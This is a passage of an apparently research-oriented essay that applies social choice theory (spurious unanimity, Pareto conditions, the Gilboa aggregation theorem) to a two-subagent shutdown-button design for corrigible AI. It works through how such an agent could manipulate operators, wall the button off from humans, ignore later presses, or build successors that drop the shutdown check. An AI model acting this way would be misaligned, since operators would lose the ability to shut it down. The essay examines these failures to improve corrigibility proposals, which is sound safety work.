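An agent that shifts its subagents' influence gives them whatever they unanimously want, including bets like the one on the cake. Alice prefers that bet to splitting the cake only if she thinks the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3, so they would never both want the bet if they agreed on the probability. An agent can honour such agreements despite the impossibility theorems if its utility can depend on what it observes. Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity still applies, because it concerns the agreements themselves and not how the whole agent makes decisions.

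### The duel

Gilboa and colleagues give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can back down. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, these numbers give each man an expected utility of

0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10,

so both would rather fight. If both thought the odds were even, each would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and neither would turn up.

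A man with these utilities wants to fight only if he puts his chance of winning above 5/6, or about 83%. Only one of them can win, so no shared estimate could make both want to fight. At any shared estimate, their expected utilities add up to −4. The men agree only because their opposite tastes and opposite beliefs "cancel out", as Gilboa and colleagues put it. The researchers conclude that society should not use the agreement to justify the duel, but they don't argue against the duel itself.

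The choice between x and y that Metschl adapted from Raiffa has the same structure. Alice prefers y only if the probability of state 1 is below 0.25, and Bob only if it is above 0.5. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Raiffa thought that averaged beliefs and utilities gave the right answer in such cases, even when they contradicted the experts' unanimous preference.

### Mongin's argument

Mongin imagines an observer who has to form a preference for the group, such as a policy-maker. His argument has three premises:

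1. The observer should have reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The members' preferences are not reasons by themselves.
3. The observer may use only the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them.

He supports the second premise by pointing out that preferring reading to gymnastics doesn't show that a person ought to read instead of exercising, or that libraries deserve more money. The preference still doesn't show this if everybody shares it. The third premise expresses the individualism behind the Pareto principle. An observer who added their own values would no longer be deriving the group's preference from its members.

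The observer can therefore rely only on the members' reasons, which in subjective expected utility theory are probabilities and utilities. The two groups in the bridge example disagree about how much the bridge will change their country and about whether the change would be good. The observer can't accept both sets of reasons, and choosing between them would require a further principle, which the third premise rules out. The agreement therefore doesn't oblige the observer either to favour or to oppose the bridge, and Mongin says the observer's deliberation has no determinate outcome.

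The argument assumes that everyone is rational and can state their reasons. Unlike the impossibility theorems, it doesn't require the group to maximise expected utility, so it also covers the weight-shifting agent. Mongin concedes that his argument is less sharp than a theorem.

*Spurious unanimity revisited* (2026) argues that an observer may be able to identify spurious agreement from preferences alone, as long as the observer doesn't consider each pair of options in isolation. In the button example, both subagents prefer the button contract to the compromise, and this preference alone doesn't reveal their reasons. But they disagree about whether continuing is better than shutting down, so their goals conflict. Both also prefer the compromise to the default. If they could have the compromise in only one button state, the task subagent would want it when the button is unpressed and the shutdown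 subagent when it is pressed, so they disagree about which state is more likely. An observer who knew these other preferences could tell that the agreement on the contract was spurious.

### How to construct a spurious agreement

Mongin also gives a general recipe. Take two members who disagree about whether outcome c is better than outcome c′, and about whether an event E is more likely to happen than not. Act a gives c if E happens and c′ if it doesn't. Act b swaps the two outcomes. After some rearranging, the difference in expected utility between a and b for member i is

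[Pi(E) − Pi(not E)] × [Ui(c) − Ui(c′)].

If member 1 thinks E likely and prefers c, both brackets are positive, and so is their product. If member 2 thinks E unlikely and prefers c′, both brackets are negative, so their product is also positive. Both members therefore prefer a.

The button contract is an act of this kind. Let E be "unpressed", c "continue" and c′ "shut down". Then act a is the contract, and act b is the perverse plan to shut down if the button is unpressed and continue if it is pressed. The difference is 1 × 10 = 10 for the task subagent and (−1) × (−10) = 10 for the shutdown subagent.

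Mongin shows that any difference in beliefs is enough for the recipe to work if the members' preferences conflict over at least one pair of outcomes and their probabilities are nonatomic, so that events can always be divided further. There are then infinitely many spurious agreements, even if the members agree about which state is more likely.

In the button example, a die can divide the case where nobody presses the button. Suppose the task subagent gives a press a probability of 0.2 and the shutdown subagent gives it 0.3, so both think a press unlikely. Let E be the event that someone presses the button, or nobody does and a fair die shows 1 or 2. The task subagent gives E a probability of 0.2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.47, and the shutdown subagent gives it 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 0.53. A plan to shut down if E happens and continue otherwise is worth about 5.3 to each of them, while the reverse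 plan is worth about 4.7, so they agree on the first plan for opposite reasons. Both still prefer the compromise, which is worth 6, so a disagreement this small produces a spurious agreement without changing what the agent does.

Mongin suspected that similar cases arise in other theories of rational choice, but didn't investigate this. The earlier example of two ambiguity-averse subagents supports his suspicion. Both preferred a coin toss to the contract, but the task subagent feared that a press was likely and the shutdown subagent feared that it was unlikely. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) calls agreements that rest on conflicting grounds superficial, and finds that a group that respects such agreements has to ignore some members' tastes.

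### Opposite reasons without uncertainty

Mongin thought agreement could be spurious even when everyone knows what will happen. In a second version of his bridge story, the bridge is certain to destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The cynics welcome the loss of tradition but regret the convenience, because they expect the poor to become more politically demanding once they are better off. The sentimentalists feel the opposite way about both effects. Each group thinks the effect it likes outweighs the other, so everyone supports the bridge. An observer who agrees with them must have sided with either the cynics or the sentimentalists, since nobody can hold both views.

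This extension of the argument is harder to accept. Suppose the compromise in the button example is to finish the current job and then stop. The task subagent likes finishing and the shutdown subagent likes stopping, so each might prefer the compromise to the default because of the part the other dislikes. If the whole agent gave this agreement no weight, it would have no reason to take a deal that benefits both subagents, and little would remain of Harsanyi's theorem, which relies on such agreements.

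In the first bridge story, one group will regret the bridge once it is built, while in the second, both groups get what they expected and are still glad of it. Gilboa and colleagues object only to agreement that combines different beliefs with different tastes, and consider the Pareto principle more convincing when members share either their beliefs or their tastes.

One could reply that no outcome is final. The end of a traditional way of life has its own uncertain consequences, so treating it as a known outcome is only a convention. Mongin found this a powerful criticism of economists who trust unanimity about outcomes but not about uncertain acts. It has less force against a designer, who can specify the outcomes at which a subagent's evaluation stops.

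### In defence of the agreement

Each duellist expects to gain, as do Alice and Bob when they bet on the cake. An outsider who stops them overrides the judgement of both, and neither thinks this serves their goals. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, raises this objection to proposals to restrict financial bets. He sees no convincing reason to stop two consenting adults from trading if they know they are trading only because their beliefs differ and the trade harms nobody else. A rule against such trades might also stop an investor who thinks a market is a bubble from betting against it. He is more open to intervening when a trader has a gambling addiction.

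Duffie regards both tastes and beliefs as personal, so he also asks why a trade should be acceptable if it comes from different tastes but not if it comes from different beliefs. If two people consider the same events impossible, one can redescribe their different beliefs as shared beliefs with state-dependent utilities, so a regulator could not tell from their choices which description was correct.

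Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, state the case for non-interference as a theorem. Their example has two states, depending on whether the oil price is above $100 in a year. Ann and Bill don't mind risk, while Cai and Djal do. The holdings below are in dollars, with the amount for a high oil price first.

| | Probability of a high price | Before trading | After trading |
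|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Bill | 1/3 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Cai | 2/3 | 2, 0.1 | 1, 1.1 |
| Djal | 1/3 | 0.1, 2 | 1.1, 1 |

Ann and Cai have the same beliefs, so a regulator should let them trade with each other. The same goes for Bill and Djal. If each trade is acceptable alone, both should be acceptable together. But the four would end up with the same holdings if Ann traded with Bill and Cai with Djal. A regulator who accepts this arrangement should still accept Ann's trade with Bill if Cai and Djal drop out, because the two trades are unrelated. The remaining trade is a pure bet. Crès and Tvede prove that a regulator who always reasons this way must permit every trade that all its participants want.

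Someone who objects to spurious agreement can reject the step that combines the two trades. No single probability makes the combined trade attractive to all four people, since Ann gains only if the probability of a high price is above one half, and Bill gains only if it is below. Crès and Tvede would answer that nobody in the combined trade has to trade with someone who holds different beliefs, so there is no speculation to object to. The theorem makes the critic's position harder to defend by showing that the critic must reject two acceptable trades merely because they happen together.

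Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, accept that voluntary trade normally benefits both sides, but think beliefs and tastes play different roles. They compare a bet on the stock market with an exchange of fruit between Alice, who prefers apples, and Bob, who prefers bananas. The two trades have the same mathematical structure, but Alice and Bob still have their tastes after the exchange, whereas once the bet is settled, the probabilities no longer matter and one person has lost money. People also try to change each other's minds about probabilities with evidence, but rarely argue that someone ought to prefer carrots to broccoli.

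They add the example of a woman who sells a ring for $100. If the buyer finds it beautiful, the sale is unproblematic. If he thinks it will let him see the future and she thinks it won't, both may still want the sale, but it begins to look like a hoax.

### When a designer assigns the beliefs

The objection to paternalism is weak when the members are subagents. Overriding an investor replaces the investor's judgement with an official's, and people have a claim to run their own lives. But the designer chose a subagent's belief that nobody will press the button, so a designer who disregards what follows from that belief doesn't overrule anyone's independent judgement.

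A person's consent can make a risky deal legitimate because that person bears the risk. But when the button subagents make a deal, the people who want to stop the machine bear most of the risk, and they are not parties to the deal. Duffie explicitly sets aside trades that harm others, so his defence doesn't cover a contract that mainly affects outsiders. Crès and Tvede's theorem doesn't transfer easily either, because it relies on adding and removing traders who each have their own holdings. Subagents share a single outcome, and adding one with a veto changes what the others can achieve.

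Consent may still matter for practical reasons. If the whole agent refuses a deal that both subagents want, the subagents share an interest in getting around the refusal. A designer who plans to ignore some unanimous preferences must therefore make sure the subagents can't act on them in another way.

Duffie's comparison between beliefs and tastes works better for subagents than for people. Gayer and colleagues distinguish the two partly because evidence and argument can change beliefs. The button subagents' assumptions don't respond to evidence, so in this respect they are more like tastes.

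The subagents can even be redescribed that way. We can't replace one subagent's beliefs with the other's, as Duffie's method would require, because the original subagents don't consider the same events impossible. But we can give both a press probability of one half. The task subagent then counts u1 double if the button is unpressed and cares about nothing if it is pressed, so it values the contract at 0.5 × 2 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, as before. The shutdown subagent counts u2 double if the button is pressed and cares about nothing otherwise, so it also values the contract at 10. Under this description, the subagents have the same beliefs and trade control over states that each matter to only one of them. This resembles the exchange of apples for bananas more than the duel.

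### The button contract as a spurious agreement

The shutdown design instead describes the subagents as having fixed utility functions and opposite assumptions about the button. On this description, their preference for the contract over the compromise is spurious. The table compares this case with the duel.

| Expected gain for each party | With its own belief | If both think the odds are even |
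|---|---|---|
| Fighting instead of not fighting | 0.10 | −2 |
| Contract instead of compromise | 4 | −1 |

No shared probability of a press, however accurate, would make both subagents prefer the contract.

Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) describe a similar case in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*. A group is about to vote on an amendment, and someone proposes requiring a two-thirds majority. Supporters and opponents both back this rule, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of the voters are on its side. Nakada and colleagues don't find this unanimity compelling, since the two beliefs contradict each other. The rule might still be a good one. A group could want a two-thirds majority for important changes because it makes decisions more stable, whichever side wins, but neither camp supported the rule for that reason.

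The button contract has a justification of this sort. The designers want the agent to follow u1 if the button is unpressed and u2 if it is pressed. By that standard, the contract yields 10 in both states and the compromise yields 6, so the designers should prefer the contract however likely they think a press is, even if they share neither subagent's assumptions. Under Mongin's third premise, an observer could not introduce this reason, because it doesn't come from the members. Designers have no such obligation to the subagents, which exist to serve a purpose the designers already have.

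An option can therefore be good even if the agreement on it is spurious. Mongin allows that an observer may end up favouring what the members spuriously agree on, provided the observer has some other basis for it. The agreement makes the agent carry out the button contract, but it is no evidence that the contract is a good plan.

In this example, genuine agreement would be worse for the designers. If both subagents thought the button was as likely to be pressed as not, they would agree on the compromise for compatible reasons, and the agent would ignore the button. The designers therefore have a reason to give the subagents different beliefs.

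A reader of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* suspected that the whole approach was wrong, because a solution to the shutdown problem shouldn't make the agent take bad bets by acting on false beliefs. But the contract itself is not a bad bet for the designers. If the task subagent prefers one plan to another, that plan does better on u1 when the button is unpressed. If the shutdown subagent prefers it too, it also does better on u2 when the button is pressed. A plan that both fully certain subagents prefer is therefore better by the designers' standard in both states, even though one subagent is always wrong about which state will occur. This reasoning holds only if the subagents are right about everything except the button's position. It fails if they agree on a plan because both falsely assume, for instance, that nothing they do can affect the button.

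## Bad choices the button subagents agree on

The task subagent and the shutdown subagent disagree about the button's position, but both assume that nothing in the world affects it, including the people who operate the agent. This assumption is false whenever the button works. Agreement that rests on a false assumption that every member shares is a *shared error*. It differs from spurious unanimity, in which the members' beliefs and goals are opposed.

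Readers of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* described several bad plans that both subagents might support. One of their objections relied on a miscalculation. The do-operator resolves that objection but also creates some of the other problems.

### The lottery objection

Suppose someone has entered the agent in a lottery whose prize is a large supply of paperclips, which the task subagent wants. Winning would also give the agent control of the button. The reader who raised this objection assumed three equally likely scenarios:

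| Scenario | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|
| No win, button pressed | 0 | 0 |
| No win, button unpressed | 0 | 0 |
| Win, agent controls the button | 6 | −6 |

The agent must decide in advance whether to press the button if it wins. The reader averaged u1 over the scenarios in which the button ends up unpressed, and u2 over those in which it ends up pressed. If the agent plans to press the button after a win, the task subagent's average is 0 and the shutdown subagent's is (0 − 6)/2 = −3. If it plans to leave the button unpressed, the averages are (0 + 6)/2 = 3 and 0. Both subagents seem to gain 3 from the second plan.

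But the plan doesn't change the chance of winning or the value of the prize. It only moves the win out of the shutdown subagent's average and into the task subagent's.

*Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* gives a simpler example of this effect for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's earlier proposal. An agent gets 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and it evaluates plans on the condition that the button stays unpressed. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5. If the agent presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so this plan seems worth 1. Similarly, if someone pressed the button every time the agent tried to kill a person, the agent would act as though people could not be killed.

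The incentive can also lead an agent to manipulate people. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that believes nobody can ever press the button. By the same reasoning, this AI would gain from terrifying its user into pressing the button after every setback.

The commenter CuriouslyNuclear at first suspected that the two-subagent design had the same flaw, but noted Wentworth's argument that the do-operator avoids it. The examples support Wentworth's argument. Under do(button = unpressed), the coin still lands tails half the time, so both plans are worth 0.5. In the lottery, the chance of winning stays at one third whatever happens to the button. The task subagent expects 6/3 = 2 and the shutdown subagent expects −6/3 = −2 under either plan, so neither subagent has a reason to prefer one plan over the other.

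### Nobody needs the operators

Normally, the operators decide to stop the agent, one of them pushes the button, a sensor detects the button's position, and a signal reaches the agent. The do-operator cuts this chain just before the button. Both subagents want everything after the cut to work, because the button contract depends on an accurate reading, but they have no such reason to protect anything before the cut.

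One reader asked whether the shutdown subagent would therefore let the agent remove the button, and Wentworth confirmed that it wouldn't veto this. The hope is that the task subagent won't bother to remove a button that it expects to stay unpressed.

Another reader predicted that the subagents would want the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no humans nearby. People could cut the wires or stand between the button and the camera, and the subagents don't think pressing it requires a person.

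The button example shows how both subagents could agree to this. Suppose that people near the button cause the sensor to misread it 5% of the time, which lowers the contract's value from 10 to 9.5 for each subagent. A vault would prevent these errors, but building it would lower the contract's value by 0.2 for each. Both subagents value the contract at 9.8 with the vault, so they prefer to build it. In reality, the vault stops anyone from reaching the button, so the agent always continues. When the operators want to stop it, the outcome is worth −0.2 on u2, compared with an average of 9.5 without the vault.

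The design also does not protect the operators, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. A designer could make u1 and u2 penalise deaths, but the protection would then come from the utility functions and not from the arrangement of subagents.

*Corrigibility thoughts II* (2017) describes a related weakness in designs that define a correction by a physical event, such as a button press. An AI with such a design may be indifferent between a human operator and a robot that presses the button in the same circumstances. Replacing the human could be expensive or lose useful private information, but an AI that wanted to preserve the shutdown system might still do so, since humans are mortal. The button subagents have even less use for an operator, because they expect the button to reach the right position without a human or a robot.

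Where the designers apply the do-operator also matters. A reader argued that if they applied it to the signal instead of the button, the subagents would agree to copy themselves onto other machines without copying the equipment that transmits the signal, because they would expect the signal to arrive anyway. The copies would never learn that someone had pressed the button. Wentworth replied that copying is harmless if the copies respect the shutdown signal, and that subagents which make assumptions about the button itself would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate.

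This reply covers the equipment between the button and the agent. But the reader's argument applies equally to the operators' access to the button, since the subagents can omit anything before the cut.

The subagents could also share a mistaken idea of what counts as a press, which is one of the problems Wentworth and Lorell leave open. If the operators replaced a button on the wall with one on a phone, both subagents might still take "the button" to mean the one on the wall. They would read accurately whether the wall button had been pressed, carry out their contract and ignore the phone.

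### A bet that always loses

The shared assumption also makes the agent easy to exploit. A reader noted that the agent would bet heavily that the button is independent of the human's decision to press it, and could lose money to anyone who knew otherwise. The following example, which doesn't come from the discussion, shows that this loss can be certain.

Let H be the event that the operators decide to press the button. Both subagents give H a probability of 0.3. In fact, the button is pressed exactly when H holds. An outsider offers the agent two tickets, and refunds the price of any ticket that is void:

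- Ticket A costs 2 and pays 10 if H holds. It is void if the button is pressed.
- Ticket B costs 6 and pays 10 if H does not hold. It is void if the button is unpressed.

Assume each unit of money adds 1 to both u1 and u2. The task subagent is sure the button will be unpressed, so it values ticket A at 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 and expects a refund for ticket B. The shutdown subagent is sure the button will be pressed, so it expects a refund for ticket A and values ticket B at 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1. Each subagent expects to gain 1 from the pair, and neither objects to either ticket.

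The table gives the agent's net gain in every combination of decision and button position.

| Operators' decision | Button | Ticket A | Ticket B | Total | Can it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | Pressed | 0 | −6 | −6 | Yes |
| Don't press | Unpressed | −2 | 0 | −2 | Yes |
| Press | Unpressed | 8 | 0 | 8 | No |
| Don't press | Pressed | 0 | 4 | 4 | No |

The agent makes money only when the button doesn't match the operators' decision, which never happens. It loses 6 if they decide to press and 2 if they don't. If the true probability of H is 0.3, the average loss is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.2.

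Strong Pareto requires the agent to buy either ticket on its own, because one subagent gains and the other is indifferent. If the outsider sells the tickets only as a pair, even weak Pareto requires the purchase, because both subagents strictly prefer it. The veto doesn't prevent the purchase, since both expect to do better than if the agent refused.

Wentworth didn't think such losses necessarily ruled out the design, because he expected corrigible agents to be inefficient in some ways. But he wanted to avoid the losses if possible, and had no argument that corrigibility requires this particular inefficiency. He suggested adding a subagent with accurate beliefs to trade against the others, but didn't know whether this would create a motive to influence the button.

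### Bets that give the agent a stake in the decision

The tickets also show how bets with outsiders could lead the agent to manipulate the button, as Wentworth and Lorell feared.

Suppose the agent buys only ticket B, and can then persuade the operators not to press the button at no cost to either subagent. Persuading them lowers the probability of H from 0.3 to 0. The shutdown subagent still assumes the button will be pressed, so the ticket's value to it rises from 1 to 10 − 6 = 4. The task subagent expects a refund either way and is indifferent. By strong Pareto, the agent should persuade the operators, and then nobody presses the button.

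Ticket A alone creates the opposite incentive: the agent would talk its operators into shutting it down if it could. Persuading them to press the button would raise the ticket's value to the task subagent from 1 to 10 − 2 = 8, while the shutdown subagent expects a refund and doesn't object.

In these cases, each subagent wants to change the operators' decision because a ticket depends on it, and assumes that this won't affect the button. The do-operator therefore removes the motive to influence the button for its own sake, but the subagents can still have other reasons to influence the people who press it. If the agent holds both tickets, persuasion that benefits one subagent harms the other, which vetoes it.

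Outsiders who can predict the agent might exploit it in a different way. Wentworth conceded that the design probably has the usual weaknesses of planning by causal effects alone, such as poor results in Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it expects the chooser to leave a small prize in an open box. A causal planner takes both boxes because its choice can't change what is already in the closed one, and it usually gets only the small prize. Both subagents plan this way, so they could agree on the worse choice even if they agreed about the button.

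### Shared error or spurious unanimity?

The subagents disagree about the button when they buy the tickets, so the purchase might look like another spurious agreement. But they don't need to disagree. Suppose both give a press the same probability p and still assume that the button is independent of H. Ticket A is worth 1 to each of them if the button is unpressed, and ticket B is worth 1 to each if it is pressed. The pair is therefore worth

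(1 − p) × 1 + p × 1 = 1

to both subagents, whatever the value of p. Their goals don't conflict over the tickets either, since both want the money.

Correcting the assumption they share removes the agreement. If both subagents knew that the button follows the operators' decision, each would expect the pair to lose 3.2 and would refuse it.

The button contract has the opposite pattern:

| Change in value | With the subagents' own beliefs | With any shared press probability, button independent of H | In reality |
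|---|---|---|---|
| Contract instead of compromise | 4 for each | Never positive for both | 4 by the designers' standard |
| Both tickets instead of neither | 1 for each | 1 for each | −2 or −6 |

By the designers' standard, the agreement on the tickets is bad, although the spurious agreement is good. To reject the tickets, an observer has to know how the button works. Mongin's argument against spurious unanimity doesn't help, because the subagents' reasons for buying the tickets don't conflict in the way he describes.

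The members of a human committee can also all be wrong about the same thing, but if they lost money on these tickets a hundred times in a row, they would probably start to suspect that the button follows the operators' decision. The subagents can have records of all hundred losses, and even a correct causal model of the button, and still buy the next pair of tickets, because no evidence changes the assumption they plan with.

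Thornley raised the broader concern that it might be hard to keep the subagents so mistaken about the chance of shutdown, and that the mistake might distort their other beliefs. Wentworth agreed.

### Settling control after the first round

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to any agents it created. Another objection to Wentworth and Lorell's proposal, raised by a reader, was that the two subagents might instead build a successor that checks the button only once, in the first round. The successor would then maximise u1 forever if the button was unpressed, or u2 forever if it was pressed.

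Suppose the operators actually have two chances to press the button, but the agent has only the two original subagents. The task subagent assumes that nobody ever presses it, and the shutdown subagent assumes a press at the first chance. The agent can build either the successor that checks once or one that keeps obeying the button:

| First press | Successor that checks once | Successor that keeps checking |
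|---|---|---|
| Never | Continues | Continues |
| First chance | Shuts down | Shuts down |
| Second chance | Continues | Shuts down |

The successors differ only in the last row, which both subagents consider impossible. Both successors are worth 10 to each subagent, so the Pareto principle doesn't require the agent to build the one that keeps checking. If checking only once saved 0.1 for each subagent, both would strictly prefer the successor that ignores the second press. As the reader pointed out, a successor that only cares about u1 would also have a reason to destroy the button eventually.

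Someone replied that the basic model has only one opportunity for a press and is meant to make the agent corrigible only for that one, so there is no second press to ignore. But the reply also implies that two subagents aren't enough for a button that people can press later.

The version with one subagent for each possible press time solves this problem. Subagent 2 assumes that the first press comes at the second chance. It assigns a value of 0 to the successor that checks once and 2 to the default, so it vetoes the successor.

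### Missing button histories

This protection depends on having a subagent for every time at which the first press could come. Suppose there are three chances to press, but the designer includes only subagents 1, 3 and ∞. Switching off the button sensor during the second chance would save 0.1 for each of them. All three would strictly prefer this, since each is certain that no first press will come then. Weak Pareto therefore requires the agent to switch the sensor off, and it will miss a press at the second chance.

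This is also a shared error. The three subagents disagree about when the first press comes, but all wrongly rule out the second chance. If the sensor stayed on, a first press at the second chance would contradict every subagent's assumption, and their contract would give none of them a claim to control. Under Critch and Russell's weight-shifting rule, every weight would fall to zero.

A designer may leave such gaps without noticing. Suppose operators can press the button at any moment, but the design has one subagent for each whole minute. If checking the button takes any effort, every subagent prefers to check it only on the minute. If the button stays down, this delays the response by less than a minute. But if it springs back up, the agent may miss the press.

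An agent that runs for longer than planned has the same problem. If a design has a thousand chances to press the button and all of them pass without a press, only subagent ∞ still has a possible history. If the operators then keep the machine running, subagent ∞ has no reason to preserve the option of shutdown. It could build a child that only maximised u1, and no other subagent would veto it. The operators might not notice, because the button would still be in place and the agent would have behaved well for a thousand steps.

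### When a veto blocks a good choice

Adding subagents closes these gaps, but each new subagent can also veto plans that the designers would want. Thornley gives the example of an investment that costs 1 at the first step and yields 10 at every later one. If the agent's goals are reasonably close to people's own and an early shutdown is unlikely, people would want the agent to invest. But the shutdown subagent in the basic design expects shutdown before any returns, so it might veto the investment.

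In the design with many press times, most of the subagents might favour investing. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that u2 counts everything the agent gains before shutdown in the same way as u1, and that shutdown itself is worth the same under either action. The totals up to shutdown are then:

| Shutdown at | Default | Invest |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Step 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Step 4 | 0 | 19 |
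| Step 5 | 0 | 29 |

Only the subagent that assumes shutdown at step 2 objects, but its veto is enough to block the investment. If the chance of shutdown at step 2 were one in a thousand, an agent with ordinary beliefs would expect to gain at least 0.999 × 9 − 0.001 × 1 = 8.99 from investing. It would invest as long as that chance was below 0.9. Each subagent can veto a plan however unlikely its assumed button history is, so the subagent with the least likely history can block a plan that does well in all the others.

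Wentworth's reply that u2 may assign the investment a quite different value than u1 does also applies here. If u2 measured only how cleanly the agent shuts down, and the investment didn't affect this, the shutdown subagent would be indifferent to the investment and so have no reason to object.

The reply shows that the veto need not block investment, but many real investments would make a clean shutdown harder. A half-built factory, for example, takes more work to close than an empty field. Suppose the investment lowers the value of an orderly shutdown from 10 to 9 in the button example. If the subagents decide on the investment after signing the button contract, the shutdown subagent will veto it to avoid losing 1. But if they negotiate both together, the task subagent can refuse to sign the contract unless the agent invests. The shutdown subagent should accept if the alternative is the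 compromise, which is worth 6.

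## Counting agreement only where beliefs coincide

The button subagents agree on the button contract because they have opposite beliefs and opposite goals, but the Pareto principle counts this agreement like any other. Gilboa and colleagues proposed a narrower principle that counts a shared preference only if the members also agree on how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. They proved that a whole can respect this principle and maximise expected utility without copying any one member.

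### Agreed events and lotteries

An event is *agreed* if every member gives it the same probability. Gilboa and colleagues call an act a *lottery* if its outcomes depend only on agreed events, so all members assign the same probabilities to its outcomes. These lotteries are acts, whereas Harsanyi's were lists of outcomes with probabilities attached. The *restricted Pareto condition* says that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the whole must be indifferent too.

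The condition does not apply to the duel, because each gentleman thinks he will probably win. It also leaves out some cases in which goals don't conflict. In a 2001 version of their paper, Gilboa and colleagues describe Mary, who prefers coffee to tea and picks the cup she believes contains coffee. Nobody else cares what she drinks, but everyone else is convinced that her cup contains the tea. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer Mary's choice, since she prefers it and the others are indifferent. Gilboa and colleagues think this is a poor reason for the group to prefer it. Mary and the others disagree about what is in the cups, so the cups are not lotteries and the condition does not apply to them.

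The three-line proof that strong Pareto is impossible for the button subagents relied on preferences like Mary's. The shutdown subagent prefers the contract to "always continue", while the task subagent is indifferent because it considers a button press impossible. The restricted condition requires nothing of the whole in this case, so the contradiction no longer follows.

The theorem assumes that every member's probabilities are nonatomic, but "pressed" does not divide into smaller events, so applying the theorem to the button requires another source of chance. Suppose the agent also has a dial that can stop anywhere on a circle. Both subagents think that every stopping point is equally likely and that the dial is independent of the button. A state of the world now consists of a button position and a dial position.

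Every event then has the form "unpressed and the dial stops in region A, or pressed and the dial stops in region B". The task subagent gives this event the probability that the dial stops in A, and the shutdown subagent gives it the probability that the dial stops in B. The subagents agree on the event's probability only if the two regions are equally large. This is still true if they are less certain, with the task subagent giving a probability of 0.1 to a press and the shutdown subagent giving 0.9.

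An act is therefore a lottery only if each outcome is equally likely whether or not the button is pressed. The compromise, "always continue", and letting the dial decide between continuing and shutting down all qualify. The button contract does not, and neither does any other plan in which pressing the button changes what the agent is likely to do, even though changing that is the purpose of a shutdown button.

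### The theorem and its proof

Let P0 and W be the probabilities and utilities of the whole. The theorem states that the restricted Pareto condition holds if and only if there are fixed numbers such that

P0(E) = λ1 × P1(E) + … + λn × Pn(E) for every event E, and

W(x) = k1 × u1(x) + … + kn × un(x) + c for every outcome x.

The belief weights λ1 to λn add up to 1. They can differ from the utility weights k1 to kn, so a member can have a large influence on the whole's beliefs and a small one on its goals.

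The proof resembles the picture for Harsanyi's theorem, with events in place of lotteries. Each event becomes a point whose coordinates are the probabilities that the whole and the members give it. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, these points form a convex set if all the probabilities are nonatomic. In the button example without the dial, the two subagents' probabilities produce only four points, which is not a convex set: (0, 0) for the impossible event, (1, 0) for "unpressed", (0, 1) for "pressed" and (1, 1) for the certain event. With the dial, the points fill the square with those corners.

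The next step uses an event E to which every member gives a probability of one half, and two outcomes, one of which the whole prefers. One act gives the preferred outcome if E happens and the other outcome if it doesn't, and a second act does the reverse. Both acts are lotteries, and every member is indifferent between them, whatever it thinks of the outcomes, because each act gives each outcome an even chance. The whole must be indifferent too, so it must also give E a probability of one half.

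This result constrains the whole's probabilities for every other event, including those on which the members disagree. Suppose member 1 gives events F and G a probability of 0.2 each and member 2 gives both 0.7, but the whole gives 0.3 to F and 0.4 to G. Then member 1 gives "not G" a probability of 0.8, member 2 gives it 0.3, and the whole gives it 0.6. Averaging the probabilities of F and "not G" yields 0.5 for each member and 0.45 for the whole. Because the set of probability triples for events is convex, some event has exactly these probabilities. But by the earlier argument about the bet at even odds, the whole must give such an event 0.5, so it cannot give 0.3 to F and 0.4 to G.

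The whole's probability for an event can therefore depend only on the members' probabilities for it. Convexity also implies that the whole's probability changes at a constant rate as the members' probabilities move along a straight line between any two points, so it is a weighted sum of their probabilities plus a constant. The constant is 0 because everyone gives the impossible event probability 0, and the weights add up to 1 because everyone gives the certain event probability 1.

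The whole therefore shares the members' probabilities for all agreed events. There are also enough of these events to construct any lottery. For example, a lottery over continuing (probability 0.5), compromising (0.3) and shutting down (0.2) requires an event to which every member gives 0.5 and, within the remaining states, another to which every member gives 0.3. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) prove in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that one can always find the next event in this way. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to the lotteries, so W is a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

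The converse is easier to prove. If the whole's probabilities and utilities are both weighted sums of this kind, the whole evaluates every lottery with the same probabilities as the members. So when each member expects equal utility from two lotteries, the whole does too, because its utility is a weighted sum of theirs.

Gilboa and colleagues found it surprising that a condition on lotteries alone determines how the whole forms its beliefs. A second condition for members who share tastes but not beliefs is unnecessary because it follows from the first. If all members have the same utilities and each is indifferent between two acts, the two weighted sums, of utilities and of beliefs, make the whole indifferent too, even if the acts are not lotteries.

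### What the weights can be

The theorem doesn't require positive weights. A whole that maximised −u1 − u2 would meet the restricted condition, just as it met Pareto indifference in Harsanyi's setting. Belief weights can be negative too. If the subagents assign probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to a press, belief weights of 1.125 and −0.125 give the whole a probability of 0, lower than either subagent's. For the original, fully certain subagents, both belief weights must lie between 0 and 1, because one is the whole's probability of a press and the other its probability of no press.

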